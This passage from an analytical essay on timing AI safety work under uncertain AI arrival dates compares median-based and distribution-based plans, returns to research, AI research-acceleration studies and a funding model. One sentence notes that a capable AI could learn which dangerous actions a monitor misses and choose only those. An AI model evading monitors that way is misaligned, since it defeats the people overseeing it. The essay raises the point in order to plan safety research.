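A funder who wanted to value these activities using single dates would need a different date for each. The six-year median would be too late for direct work and too early for capacity building.

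The top row matters because nobody knows how quickly the returns to safety research diminish. In the appendix to his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt warns that his models depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and that a different rate could change the conclusions substantially. If returns diminished faster, so that an extra unit of direct work was worth 1/T², the median would undervalue direct work and capacity building by the same factor. The funder would then be dividing money between them correctly, although both might still deserve more than the plan gives them.

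The size of the error also depends heavily on how wide the forecast is. With a log-spread of 0.5, the 80% interval runs from 3.2 to 11.4 years, the average of 1/T is 1.13 times its value at the median, and the average of T² is 1.65 times its value at the median. With a log-spread of 1.4, the interval runs from 1 to 36 years, and the factors are 2.7 and about 50.

Funders can make another error when they compare two options across several dates, by calculating the ratio of the two values for each date and then averaging those ratios. Cotton-Barratt notes that the correct figure is the ratio of the average values. In this example, the average ratio would make capacity building look 90 times as valuable as direct work, when the true figure is 4.5. The average is inflated by late dates, when direct work is worth so little that the ratio is enormous, even though few of those dates are likely.

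### How far to trust the tails

A funder should be suspicious of the factor of 7.4 because, under this forecast, half of the average value of T² comes from the 2.3% chance that AI takes more than 44 years to arrive. The figure for direct work depends less on extreme cases, but half of it still comes from the 16% chance that AI arrives within 2.2 years.

Neither formula is believable at these extremes. A training programme can't keep adding useful researchers in the same way for 44 years, because it will run out of good applicants or its graduates will retire. Extra direct work can't be most valuable when AI arrives next week, because nobody would have time to use the results.

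The next table adds simple limits. The value of an extra unit of capacity building grows with T² up to a certain year and then stays constant. An extra unit of direct work is still worth 1/T, but it is worth nothing if AI arrives too soon for anyone to use the work.

| Kind of work and its limit | Average relative to the value at the median |
|---|---|
| Capacity building, no limit | 7.4 times |
| Capacity building, growth stops after 30 years | 3.9 times |
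| Capacity building, growth stops after 20 years | 2.8 times |
| Capacity building, growth stops after 10 years | 1.35 times |
| Direct work, no limit | 1.65 times |
| Direct work, useless if AI arrives within one year | 1.3 times |
| Direct work, useless if AI arrives within two years | 0.89 times |

Reasonable limits can reverse the funder's decision. If capacity building stops gaining value after ten years and direct work is useful immediately, a median-based plan gives too little to direct work relative to capacity building. The errors in valuing the two are equal if capacity building stops gaining value after about 12 years. If direct work takes two years to become useful, it is worth only 0.89 times its median-based estimate.

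The Forethought essay gives a stronger reason to limit capacity building. Ord argues that compounding growth is one of the main ways slow projects can achieve far more than quick ones. But under a log-normal forecast, if a community grew by 20% a year until AI arrived, its average size at that point would be infinite, because the probability of a very long wait falls too slowly to offset the growth. A funder who believes in compounding growth therefore has to estimate when it will stop, and that estimate may affect the decision more than the median does.

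## A worked example: how the shape of returns changes the best schedule

A funder can pay for a little more of both capacity building and direct work at the same time. A small team usually has the same few people for both, so it has to decide when to stop preparing and start the research. An essay from the Global Priorities Project argues that growth and self-improvement are most valuable early on, while other work on existential risk is more valuable later. It recommends putting more effort into the first kind of work for the decade after it was written. How long a single team should prepare depends on the shape of returns, as a small invented example shows.

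### One team and three possible dates

Suppose AI arrives in 2, 6 or 16 years, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. The median is 6 years and the mean is 7.5.

The team starts with one unit of capacity and adds another for each year it spends building. After s years it stops building and does direct work until AI arrives at T. It then has a capacity of 1 + s and T − s years left, so the research it completes is

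R = (1 + s)(T − s),

or zero if AI arrives before s. For example, if the team builds for two years and AI arrives in six, it completes 3 × 4 = 12 units.

Building for slightly longer makes each of the remaining T − s years more productive, but the team loses research time at a capacity of 1 + s. These effects balance when T − s = 1 + s, so the best building time for a known date is (T − 1)/2. That is half a year if AI arrives in 2 years, 2.5 years if it arrives in 6, and 7.5 years if it arrives in 16. The median-based plan is therefore to build for 2.5 years, which produces 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 units by the median date.

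### Why a certain date makes the shape irrelevant

The team cares about research only because it makes a good outcome more likely. One member might think the first few results provide most of the benefit, while another thinks research achieves little until there is a lot of it. If both were sure that AI would arrive in six years, they would disagree about the chance of success but still choose the same schedule, including when to stop building. This is because, as long as more research is always better, the schedule that produces the most research also has the best chance of success.

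No schedule produces the most research at all three possible dates. Cutting the team's building time from 2.5 years to 1.13 means it completes 1.9 more units if AI arrives in 2 years, 1.9 fewer if it arrives in 6, and 15.6 fewer if it arrives in 16. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the first two units are worth compared with another 16 on top of 32, which is determined by the shape of returns.

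The next table compares the median-based plan with the best plan for three shapes of returns. With R/(R + 4), the value is a chance of success and returns are concave. Four units give even odds, and each unit adds less than the one before. With R, every unit adds the same amount. With R², returns are convex, so each unit adds more than the one before.

| Value of research | Years spent building | AI in 2 years | AI in 6 years | AI in 16 years | Average |
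|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R/(R + 4) | 2.5 (median-based) | 0% | 75% | 92% | 60.7% |
| R/(R + 4) | 1.13 (best) | 32% | 72% | 89% | 66.2% |
| R | 2.5 (median-based) | 0 | 12.3 | 47.3 | 17.9 |
| R | 4.17 (best) | 0 | 9.5 | 61.1 | 20.0 |
| R² | 2.5 (median-based) | 0 | 150 | 2,233 | 633 |
| R² | 7.5 (best) | 0 | 0 | 5,220 | 1,305 |

The values in the last four rows are in arbitrary units. Dividing them by a constant turns them into probabilities without changing the best plan. If the chance of success is R/100, for instance, the median-based plan succeeds 17.9% of the time and the best plan 20.0%. If it is R²/10,000, the figures are 6.3% and 13.1%.

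### Concave returns: starting sooner

When the chance of success is R/(R + 4), the median-based plan starts direct work too late. If AI arrives in two years, the team is still building and has no research to show for it. Switching from building to direct work after about 1.1 years gives a 32% chance of success in that case, which adds 7.9 percentage points to the overall chance. Switching early also lowers the overall chance by about 2.5 points through the cases where AI arrives in 6 or 16 years, but this loss is small because the team would already have plenty of research by then.

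A team that tests only small changes to its plan would miss this. Building for 2.5 years is already too long if AI arrives in two years, so building slightly longer does no further harm in that case, and it helps if AI arrives in 16 years. The overall chance of success rises from 60.7% to 60.8% at about 2.7 years and then falls. Shortening the building time first lowers the chance to 60.3% at two years, then raises it to 66.2%. A planner who checks the average marginal value at the median-based plan would therefore move in the wrong direction. That check finds the best plan only if the average value has a single peak, so here the planner has to compare whole schedules.

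Concave returns can also favour a later start. Suppose the problem is harder, and the team needs k units for even odds instead of four, so its chance of success is R/(R + k). When k is 12, building for about 1.5 years is as good as building for about 2.9. Above that, the team does better to give up on the two-year date and build for longer than the median-based plan recommends. At k = 20, the best building time is about three years, but the gain over the median-based plan is only a quarter of a percentage point.

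### Proportional returns: starting later

If value is proportional to R, the team should build for about 4.2 years, so the median-based plan starts direct work too early. Building for longer raises the average by about 12%, from 17.9 to 20.0.

Part of the reason is that the mean is later than the median. If R could fall below zero when AI arrived while the team was still building, the average of R would be exactly (1 + s)(7.5 − s). The team could then plan as if AI were certain to arrive at the mean date, and would build for 3.25 years. But R cannot fall below zero, so once the team has built for more than two years, R for the two-year date stays at zero however much longer it builds. The team can then disregard that date and plan only for the other two, which average 9⅓ years. The best building time for an arrival in 9⅓ years is 4.17 years.

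This result depends heavily on the late date. Under proportional returns, moving that date from 16 years away to 25 makes the best building time jump to 12 years. The jump happens when the late date passes about 18 years, because giving up on the six-year date as well then becomes worthwhile. With R/(R + 4), the same change moves the best building time only from 1.13 to 1.10 years. A team with concave returns like these can leave most arguments about the far tail unresolved, but a team with proportional returns may need to settle them before it can choose a schedule.

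### Convex returns: building past the median

If value is proportional to R², the best plan is to build for 7.5 years, which is past the median date. The team would have a 75% chance of achieving nothing, but the plan's average value would still be about twice that of the median-based plan, because 72 units of research are worth much more than 47.

Even under the median-based plan, 88% of the average value comes from the 25% chance that AI arrives in 16 years. The planner chose the schedule to suit the six-year date, which contributes only 12%.

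Few organisations would follow the 7.5-year plan, and they would be right to ask for strong evidence of convex returns first. The next table shows the average value of each schedule under each shape of returns, including the value a team gets if it plans for the wrong shape.

| Years spent building | R/(R + 4) | R | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 66.2% | 13.6 | 305 |
| 2.5 | 60.7% | 17.9 | 633 |
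| 4.17 | 58.6% | 20.0 | 979 |
| 7.5 | 23.7% | 18.1 | 1,305 |

A team that builds for 7.5 years when returns are really R/(R + 4) has a 24% chance of success when it could have had 66%. A team that makes the opposite mistake, building for 1.13 years when returns are R², gets less than a quarter of the value it could have had.

The median-based plan avoids the worst of both mistakes, which may be part of its appeal, but building for 4.17 years is a better compromise in this example. It achieves at least 75% of the best possible value under every shape, while the median-based plan achieves only 49% under convex returns. Unless the team is fairly confident that its returns are concave, it should probably build for longer than 2.5 years.

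### The value of the stochastic solution

Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, has a name for what a planner loses by planning for one value of an uncertain quantity. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, defined it as the potential benefit of solving the full problem instead of one in which expected values replace the uncertain quantities. For plans whose value should be as high as possible, it is

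VSS = (average value of the best plan over all dates) − (average value of the plan made for one date).

The VSS is never negative, because a planner who considers every date can still choose the single-date plan. Birge's comparison uses the mean, but *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* allows any single reference scenario, so a planner can use the median. In the next table, the middle column uses the median and the last column uses the mean date of 7.5 years. A team planning for the mean date would build for 3.25 years. The percentages are gains over the single-date plan.

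| Value of research | VSS against the median-based plan | VSS against the mean-based plan |
|---|---|---|
| R/(R + 4) | 5.5 points (9%) | 5.7 points (9%) |
| R | 2.1 (12%) | 0.6 (3%) |
| R² | 672 (106%) | 503 (63%) |

Switching from the median to the mean removes most of the loss under proportional returns and some of it under convex returns, but makes the plan slightly worse under these concave returns. No single date gives the best plan for all three shapes of returns.

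According to *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021), a small VSS means planning with expected values may be good enough, and a large one means it is not. In the textbook example, a farmer must divide land between crops before knowing whether yields will be average, 20% higher or 20% lower. *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* gives the farmer's average profit as $107,240 when planning for average yields and $108,390 when planning for all three. The VSS is therefore $1,150, or about 1%, which may not justify much extra effort.

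Larger losses occur in practical planning problems. *Stochastic project management* (2018) studied how to schedule projects and assign staff with several skills when the amount of work is uncertain. The VSS rose with the uncertainty, and reached 30–100% in some cases with many projects and many skills per worker. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) compared plans for protecting health facilities from floods. With budgets of $300 million and $600 million, a plan based on average flood depths could not reduce the impact as much as plans based on the whole range of floods. The gains in the AI example are therefore not unusual in size, although its figures are invented and the gain under convex returns is at the top of the 30–100% range.

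### The same problem in a bee colony

Some bees and wasps face a similar choice every year. A colony can produce workers, which make it more productive, or young queens and males, which are its only contribution to the next generation. The season ends at an uncertain time, and workers that haven't helped raise young queens or males by then have added nothing to the colony's success.

If the length of the season is certain, a colony's best strategy is to produce only workers and then switch abruptly to producing only queens and males. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* that the best time to switch is earlier when the season's length varies more.

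That is the same direction as for the team with R/(R + 4), for a similar reason. The biologists measured success by the geometric mean of a colony's output over many years, which multiplies the yearly outputs instead of adding them, so one year with no offspring makes the whole product zero. Maximising a geometric mean is the same as maximising the average logarithm, which makes returns concave. In the AI example, this measure rules out building for two years or more, and the best building time is about 1.2 years.

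The bees' measure doesn't automatically suit a safety team. A strategy that fails completely in one year can wipe out a family line of bees, however well it would have done in later years. AI will arrive only once, so the team's chances at different dates add up instead of multiplying. The bee model supports an earlier start for a team whose returns are already concave, but it provides no evidence that safety research has concave returns.

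Mitesser and colleagues also asked when a colony should produce workers and young queens at the same time. With an average season of 50 foraging days, a single abrupt switch was still best when the season could be up to 10 days shorter or longer. When it could vary by 15 days, a period of mixed production was better. This period began with a short burst of almost pure reproduction, which protected the colony against an early end to the season.

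The AI dates are much more spread out than that, so a single switch is probably too restrictive for the team as well. Suppose the team builds for one year, does direct work for one year, builds for another year, and then does direct work until AI arrives. It completes 2, 11 or 41 units, depending on when AI arrives. With R/(R + 4), its chance of success is 67.8%, compared with 66.2% for the best plan with one switch. The early year of direct work means the team has some research done if AI arrives in two years, and it can still expand if AI takes longer.

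### Learning, other researchers and help from AI

The team in the example chooses its schedule at the start and never changes it. A real team would follow the news and could revise its plan. No news could help more than knowing the date from the start, which would let the team build for exactly the right time. With R/(R + 4), this would raise its chance of success to 70.4%, 4.2 points better than the best single-switch plan. Planning over the whole distribution adds 5.5 points, so here it helps more than a perfect forecast would afterwards. For the farmer, by contrast, a perfect forecast would be worth $7,016, about six times the VSS.

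The example also assumes that nobody else is working on the problem. If other researchers will have completed the same X units by every possible date, the best schedule under R/(R + 4) is the one for a problem that needs 4 + X units for even odds. The earlier and later starts are then equally good when X is 8. But other people will probably have done much more by year 16 than by year 2, which would make the team's early research more valuable relative to its late research.

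AI could also speed up the research before it becomes transformative. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive in six years, and AI makes the team five times as productive in the last year before then. The best building time rises from 2.5 to 4.5 years. This assumes that AI multiplies a team's output by the same factor whatever the team's size. If AI can do the work of the people the team has trained, building adds less capacity and the team should start direct work sooner.

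Finally, the formula treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. But a larger team can't do some research much faster, because each question depends on the answer to the previous one. A team with that kind of problem should start direct work earlier, whichever of the three shapes its returns follow.

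## Evidence on how safety research pays off with time

The small team's best building time ranged from about one year to 7.5 years, depending only on the shape of returns. A planner therefore needs some idea of which shape is realistic, but no published survey or measurement seems to answer this for safety research. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimates compare the total work that different problems will receive, and Levin's multipliers compare leverage at different dates, but neither shows how much a tenth year of research adds compared with the first.

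Planners have to rely on theoretical arguments, data from other kinds of research, and recent tests of how well AI itself does research.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The best-known argument for concave returns doesn't rely on data about safety research. Cotton-Barratt argued for logarithmic returns on the grounds that people's estimates of how much work a poorly understood problem will take tend to span several orders of magnitude. For example, someone might think a safety problem will take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with the true figure equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range.

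Let D be the amount of work the problem needs, and let x be the amount researchers do before AI arrives. They succeed if D is no larger than x. If D lies between a and b, and its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, then

P(D ≤ x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a).

The range from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years spans four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but takes ten times as much extra work. When the total is x researcher-years, one more adds about 1/(x ln(b/a)) to the chance of success, which is 0.11 percentage points at x = 100 and 0.001 points at x = 10,000.

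These returns are concave even if partial solutions are worthless. A problem that needs 3,000 researcher-years might remain unsolved after 2,999, but the curve is smooth because the planner doesn't know where the threshold is and averages over the possibilities.

The argument weakens as people learn how hard the problem is. Suppose the logarithm of the difficulty follows a bell curve, with a median of 1,000 researcher-years. If the 80% interval runs from about 50 to 19,000, marginal returns increase only for the first five researcher-years, by which point the chance of success is about 1%. If the interval runs from 530 to 1,900, marginal returns increase until about 780 researcher-years, by which point the chance is 31%. Cotton-Barratt recommends modelling the difficulty directly when people have a better idea of it.

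Logarithmic returns are therefore a reasonable default for a problem that nobody understands well, such as making superintelligence reliably safe, but a poor guide to familiar engineering work, such as extending a working monitoring system to a new model.

### From researcher-years to calendar years

Even if returns to work are logarithmic, returns to time may not be, because the field has already done some work and may keep growing.

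Suppose researchers have worked at a constant rate for 12 years without solving the problem, and AI arrives after T more years. Their total work will be 1 + T/12 times what it is now, so the chance of success rises with ln(1 + T/12). Doubling the wait from 3 years to 6 adds 0.18 to this logarithm, doubling it again adds 0.29, and the next doubling adds 0.41. Because each doubling adds more than the last, using the median of a log-normal forecast underestimates the value of the research. The median would give exactly the right value if the field were starting from nothing.

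Growth has a larger effect. If the total work grows by 25% a year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. In the example with four factors of ten, that adds about 2.4 percentage points a year, so the benefit is proportional to the extra time. This holds only while the growth continues. A rate of 25% is also ambitious for total work, since it is the top of the range MacAskill and Taylor gave for the historical growth of the effective altruism community.

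Some safety teams have recently grown much faster than that. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The company hired new people and moved existing researchers into the work. Growth picked up significantly after the company responded to a security incident in July, so projecting the same rate over many years would be unwise. The figure also doesn't measure the results of the work.

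### Diminishing returns in other research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured returns to research in several older fields by dividing each field's rate of progress by its number of researchers. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

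This is good evidence that a constant rate of improvement becomes harder to sustain. But the study measures progress in percentages, and the returns curve could have a different shape in another unit. Doubling the transistors on a modern chip adds far more transistors than a doubling did in 1971, so counting transistors could make returns look convex. Safety research has no agreed unit of progress, apart from the chance of a good outcome, which nobody can observe.

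AI research probably has diminishing returns too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes how researchers find the easier software improvements first, but better AI systems help them find the next ones. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Both could be right, because progress can stay fast for a year without AI research becoming self-sustaining.

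Progress can also be uneven. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, contestants developed a training method called Muon, which alone cut the training time by 21%. If new methods like this make more easy improvements possible, returns may diminish for a while, rise suddenly, and then diminish again. AI safety research is only a decade or two old, so it could have several such jumps ahead, but nobody can plan when they will happen.

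### Thresholds and sequences

The case for convex returns is strongest when a safety plan fails unless every part works. Suppose researchers must solve three independent problems with equal chances of success. Raising the chance for each problem from 20% to 30% increases the chance of solving all three by about two percentage points, from about 1% to 3%. Raising it from 70% to 80% increases the chance of solving all three by about 17 points, from 34% to 51%.

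Plenty of safety work has no such threshold. A monitoring system that catches only 80% of dangerous actions is still useful. It might become much less useful if a more capable AI could identify the actions the system misses and choose only those. The same method could therefore have concave returns for today's models and convex returns for superintelligence.

Work that people have to do in sequence produces an S-shaped curve. The next table compares a problem with one step that takes six years on average and a problem with three steps that each take two years on average. Within each step, the chance of finishing is the same every month.

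| Years until AI arrives | Chance of success with one step | Chance of success with three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 8% |
| 4 | 49% | 32% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% |
| 12 | 86% | 94% |

The one-step problem has concave returns throughout. With three steps, returns are convex for the first four years, because researchers are unlikely to finish early, and concave after that. Cook and Corlouer also use an S-shaped success curve in their model of safety spending.

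These examples show how convexity could arise, but they are not evidence that safety research has it. A planner who relies on convexity should be able to name the steps that must happen in order, or the parts that are useless on their own.

### Ord's five effects

Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project is still the most useful account of why work on existential risk may be worth more at one time than at another. He describes five effects, one that favours doing the work later and four that favour doing it earlier. The last column of the table shows what each effect suggests about how much a longer wait for AI would add.

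| Effect | Best time for the work | Value of a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness: people cannot see distant problems clearly | Later | Each extra year adds less |
| Course setting: finding and switching to a better direction | Earlier | Each extra year on the better course adds about the same |
| Self-improvement: gaining lasting skills or influence | Earlier | Each extra year of using them adds about the same |
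| Growth: attracting people and money | Earlier | Each extra year adds more, until growth levels off |
| Serial depth: completing stages in order | Earlier | Extra years add little until the last stages are within reach |

The main reason to delay direct work is that it is hard to foresee which work will prove useful. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved their part anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

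This effect makes returns to time concave. Suppose work done 30 years before AI arrives is worth a tenth as much as work done just before it, and that the value falls by a constant percentage with each year further from arrival. Ten years of constant effort are then worth about seven years of last-minute work, twenty years about ten, and forty years about twelve. A longer timeline mostly adds early years, when researchers are likely to work on the wrong thing.

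Growth, by contrast, favours early work. Ord suggested that an hour spent building the movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. But he expected this growth to level off once the people who were easiest to interest had joined, and warned that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. After growth levels off, the benefit is like that of self-improvement. An organisation that once raised $10,000 a year might now raise $1 million, but the amount no longer multiplies every few years.

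Ord was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, much less than the decades that most forecasts then allowed. That head start matters far more under the earliest of today's forecasts.

Ord recommended more of this preparation for a decade that has now passed. He based that advice on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Many forecasts are now much earlier, so by the same reasoning direct work should get a larger share, except from planners who expect AI to take decades more. Ord offered his estimates of the size of these effects as plausible guesses, so they aren't enough to determine how large that share should be.

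### How much AI speeds up research

When Ord wrote his essay, AI did very little research. If AI now makes each researcher far more productive, the last years before transformative AI could matter more than all the earlier ones. Three studies from October and November 2026 help show how large this effect might be.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate covers only well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

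METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the index, AI alone therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), in line with Lifland and colleagues' estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from staff, with users of the best internal model rating themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these ratings very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

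The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so METR warned that it may overstate the improvement. People also still do the hardest parts of the research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

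*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill, how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The models worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

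The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

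The models' final results improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' final scores, they doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI's speed at reaching a good result may therefore be improving faster than its ability to go beyond that result. This would help safety research most with problems that people could solve given more time, and least with problems that need better results than experts now achieve.

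Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for inventions, meaning at least one structural component absent from the literature. They found none, but the human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this as evidence against AI.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Owen describes this as early evidence, and the comparison involves only one human method.

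Open-ended research seems difficult for similar reasons. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents wrote papers on two research questions, and the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both papers. Agents do some parts of research much better than others. At OpenAI, they succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

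### Whether safety research speeds up as much

All of these measurements concern AI research in general, much of which has a clear score. Safety researchers often lack one, for example when they want to know whether a model would behave well in a situation that nobody can safely create, or whether it is hiding something.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their problems without telling the models how the results would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drops were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the experts, who had known the scoring method. Still, progress between models was just as fast without this information, so lacking it might delay AI's help with safety research by only a few months.

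Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is a more direct test, in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Experts' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, so the benchmark had to rely on cases where discussion produced more agreement. If experts can barely agree on which project is more promising, it's not surprising that nobody has measured how the returns to safety research change over time.

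Benchmark scores can also rise without the underlying skill improving. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said it was unclear whether training a model to do well on one hard-to-check research test would help it with others. *TasteVal* doesn't test how well models choose research problems, and evidence from political science suggests this may be harder for AI than designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

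For planning, the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research matters more than its absolute speed. Suppose advanced AI would arrive in six years if AI tools did not speed up research. If the tools make both capabilities and safety research 1.9 times as fast, advanced AI arrives in about 3.2 years, and safety researchers still complete six years' worth of work. If capabilities research becomes 1.9 times as fast but safety research only 1.3 times, safety researchers complete about 4.1 years' worth, roughly a third less than they would have without the tools.

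### Bostrom's assumed rates of safety progress

Some safety research may have to wait until AGI-level systems exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that progress would then speed up sharply for a short time, because researchers could study the actual system and use its abilities in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". Until then, researchers can study only weaker models and develop methods that might carry over.

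Bostrom divides the future into periods and assumes that safety work cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

| Period | Cut in remaining risk per year | Length | Share of risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5% or 10% | Up to 20 years | 60% or 35% after ten years |
| AGI available, very rapid progress | 70% | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Fast progress | 25% | 1 year | 75% |
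| Slower progress | 5% or 10% | 5 years | 77% or 59% |
| Very slow progress | 2% | No limit | 90% after five years |

The last column gives the risk left at the end of each period as a share of the risk at its start, unless an entry states another time. Together, the two fast periods reduce the risk by 48% in 1.3 years. Before AGI, the same reduction would take about 13 years if the risk fell by 5% a year, or about six years at 10%.

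Within each period, returns to research diminish. If the initial risk is 50% and each year of work cuts the remaining risk by 10%, the first year removes five percentage points and the tenth removes about two. AGI's arrival interrupts this pattern, because work in the next few months removes far more risk than work in the year before.

The rates are assumptions, and Bostrom's reasons for them support a temporary speed-up better than they support any particular size or length. The assumed lengths strongly affect his results. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause before deployment for eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk, judged by the interests of people alive today. Some pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of these the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. If the very rapid period lasted six months instead,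 many of these pauses would probably change.

Developers also have to wait long enough to use the windfall. Bostrom notes that the leading company is currently only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for 1.3 years without losing its lead. By his figures, a 0.3-year pause would cut the risk by 30%.

In Bostrom's model, the windfall follows AGI whether AGI arrives in five years or twenty, so it does not by itself make a late arrival more valuable than an early one. It does give planners a reason to prepare for the months around AGI's arrival, whenever that is.

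### Early work that AI could replace or multiply

A burst of AI-assisted research could make earlier human work almost irrelevant or far more valuable. If returns are logarithmic, an extra unit of ordinary research is worth less when AI will soon add a lot of similar research. Suppose people complete 10 units a year for five years, and AI helps them complete another 100 in the sixth. The six-year total is then 150 units instead of 60, so an early unit adds only 40% as much to the chance of success as it would without AI.

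Early work on checking AI's results, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the burst grows. Suppose people can verify only 20% of the 100 units produced in the sixth year, and the rest are useless because nobody can trust them. The usable total is 70. If earlier work raises the share that people can verify to 30%, the total rises to 80, which is as good as ten extra units of direct research. If the burst produced 1,000 units, the same improvement would add 100 usable units.

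Nesov's argument for starting long research agendas early also relies on this second effect, since an unfinished agenda could guide AI systems that do most of the later work. OpenAI relied on it too in its 2023 plan to spend the first years learning which techniques could make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy. Both kinds of preparation have to happen before the burst begins. A team that expects AI to do most safety research therefore has a reason to postpone work that AI could easily repeat, but not work that makes AI's research trustworthy.

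## How much a median-based plan loses and how much revision recovers

People who plan around a median forecast often say the choice of date matters little, because they can change the plan when the forecast changes. Nobody has measured the returns to safety research, so estimates of how much such a plan loses and how much revision recovers have to come from models with guessed inputs. One of the most detailed is a model of how quickly a funder should spend its money before AI arrives.

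### A funder with an unknown deadline

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research stands for the knowledge and people needed to make AGI go well if safety researchers fully controlled its development. Influence stands for how much control those researchers have over the companies that will build it.

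In the model, money, research and influence are stocks that rise and fall. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%. Spending has strongly diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget raises that year's output by only 23%, and doubling the influence budget raises its output by 15%. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated. Influence loses half its value in less than three years because the companies where safety researchers have friends may fall behind. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

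Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The user chooses two points for the arrival date, such as a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, and the model fits a log-normal distribution to them.

Without influence, decay and competition, the model reduces to three equations:

M′(t) = r × M(t) − x(t)

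R′(t) = x(t)^η

U = ∫ p(t) × 1/(1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

M is the money left, r is its growth rate, and x is the amount the funder spends each year. R is the stock of research, and η sets how quickly returns diminish. In the last equation, p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The fraction beside it is the chance of success, which reaches 50% when research reaches R₀ and rises more steeply if l is larger. The aim of a distribution-based plan is to maximise U, the chance of success averaged over every arrival date. The full model also discounts later success by 2% a year, to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work irrelevant.

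### Gains over simple spending rules

Cook and Corlouer mainly compared their best plan with a rule of spending 2% of the money on research and 2% on influence every year. That 4% total is slightly more than the community was spending in 2022, which they estimated at no more than 3%. The table shows how much higher U is under the best plan.

| Median date for AGI | Gain if success is easy | Gain at medium difficulty | Gain if success is hard |
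|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 38% | 39% | 12% |
| 2040 | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| 2050 | 12% | 12% | 2% |

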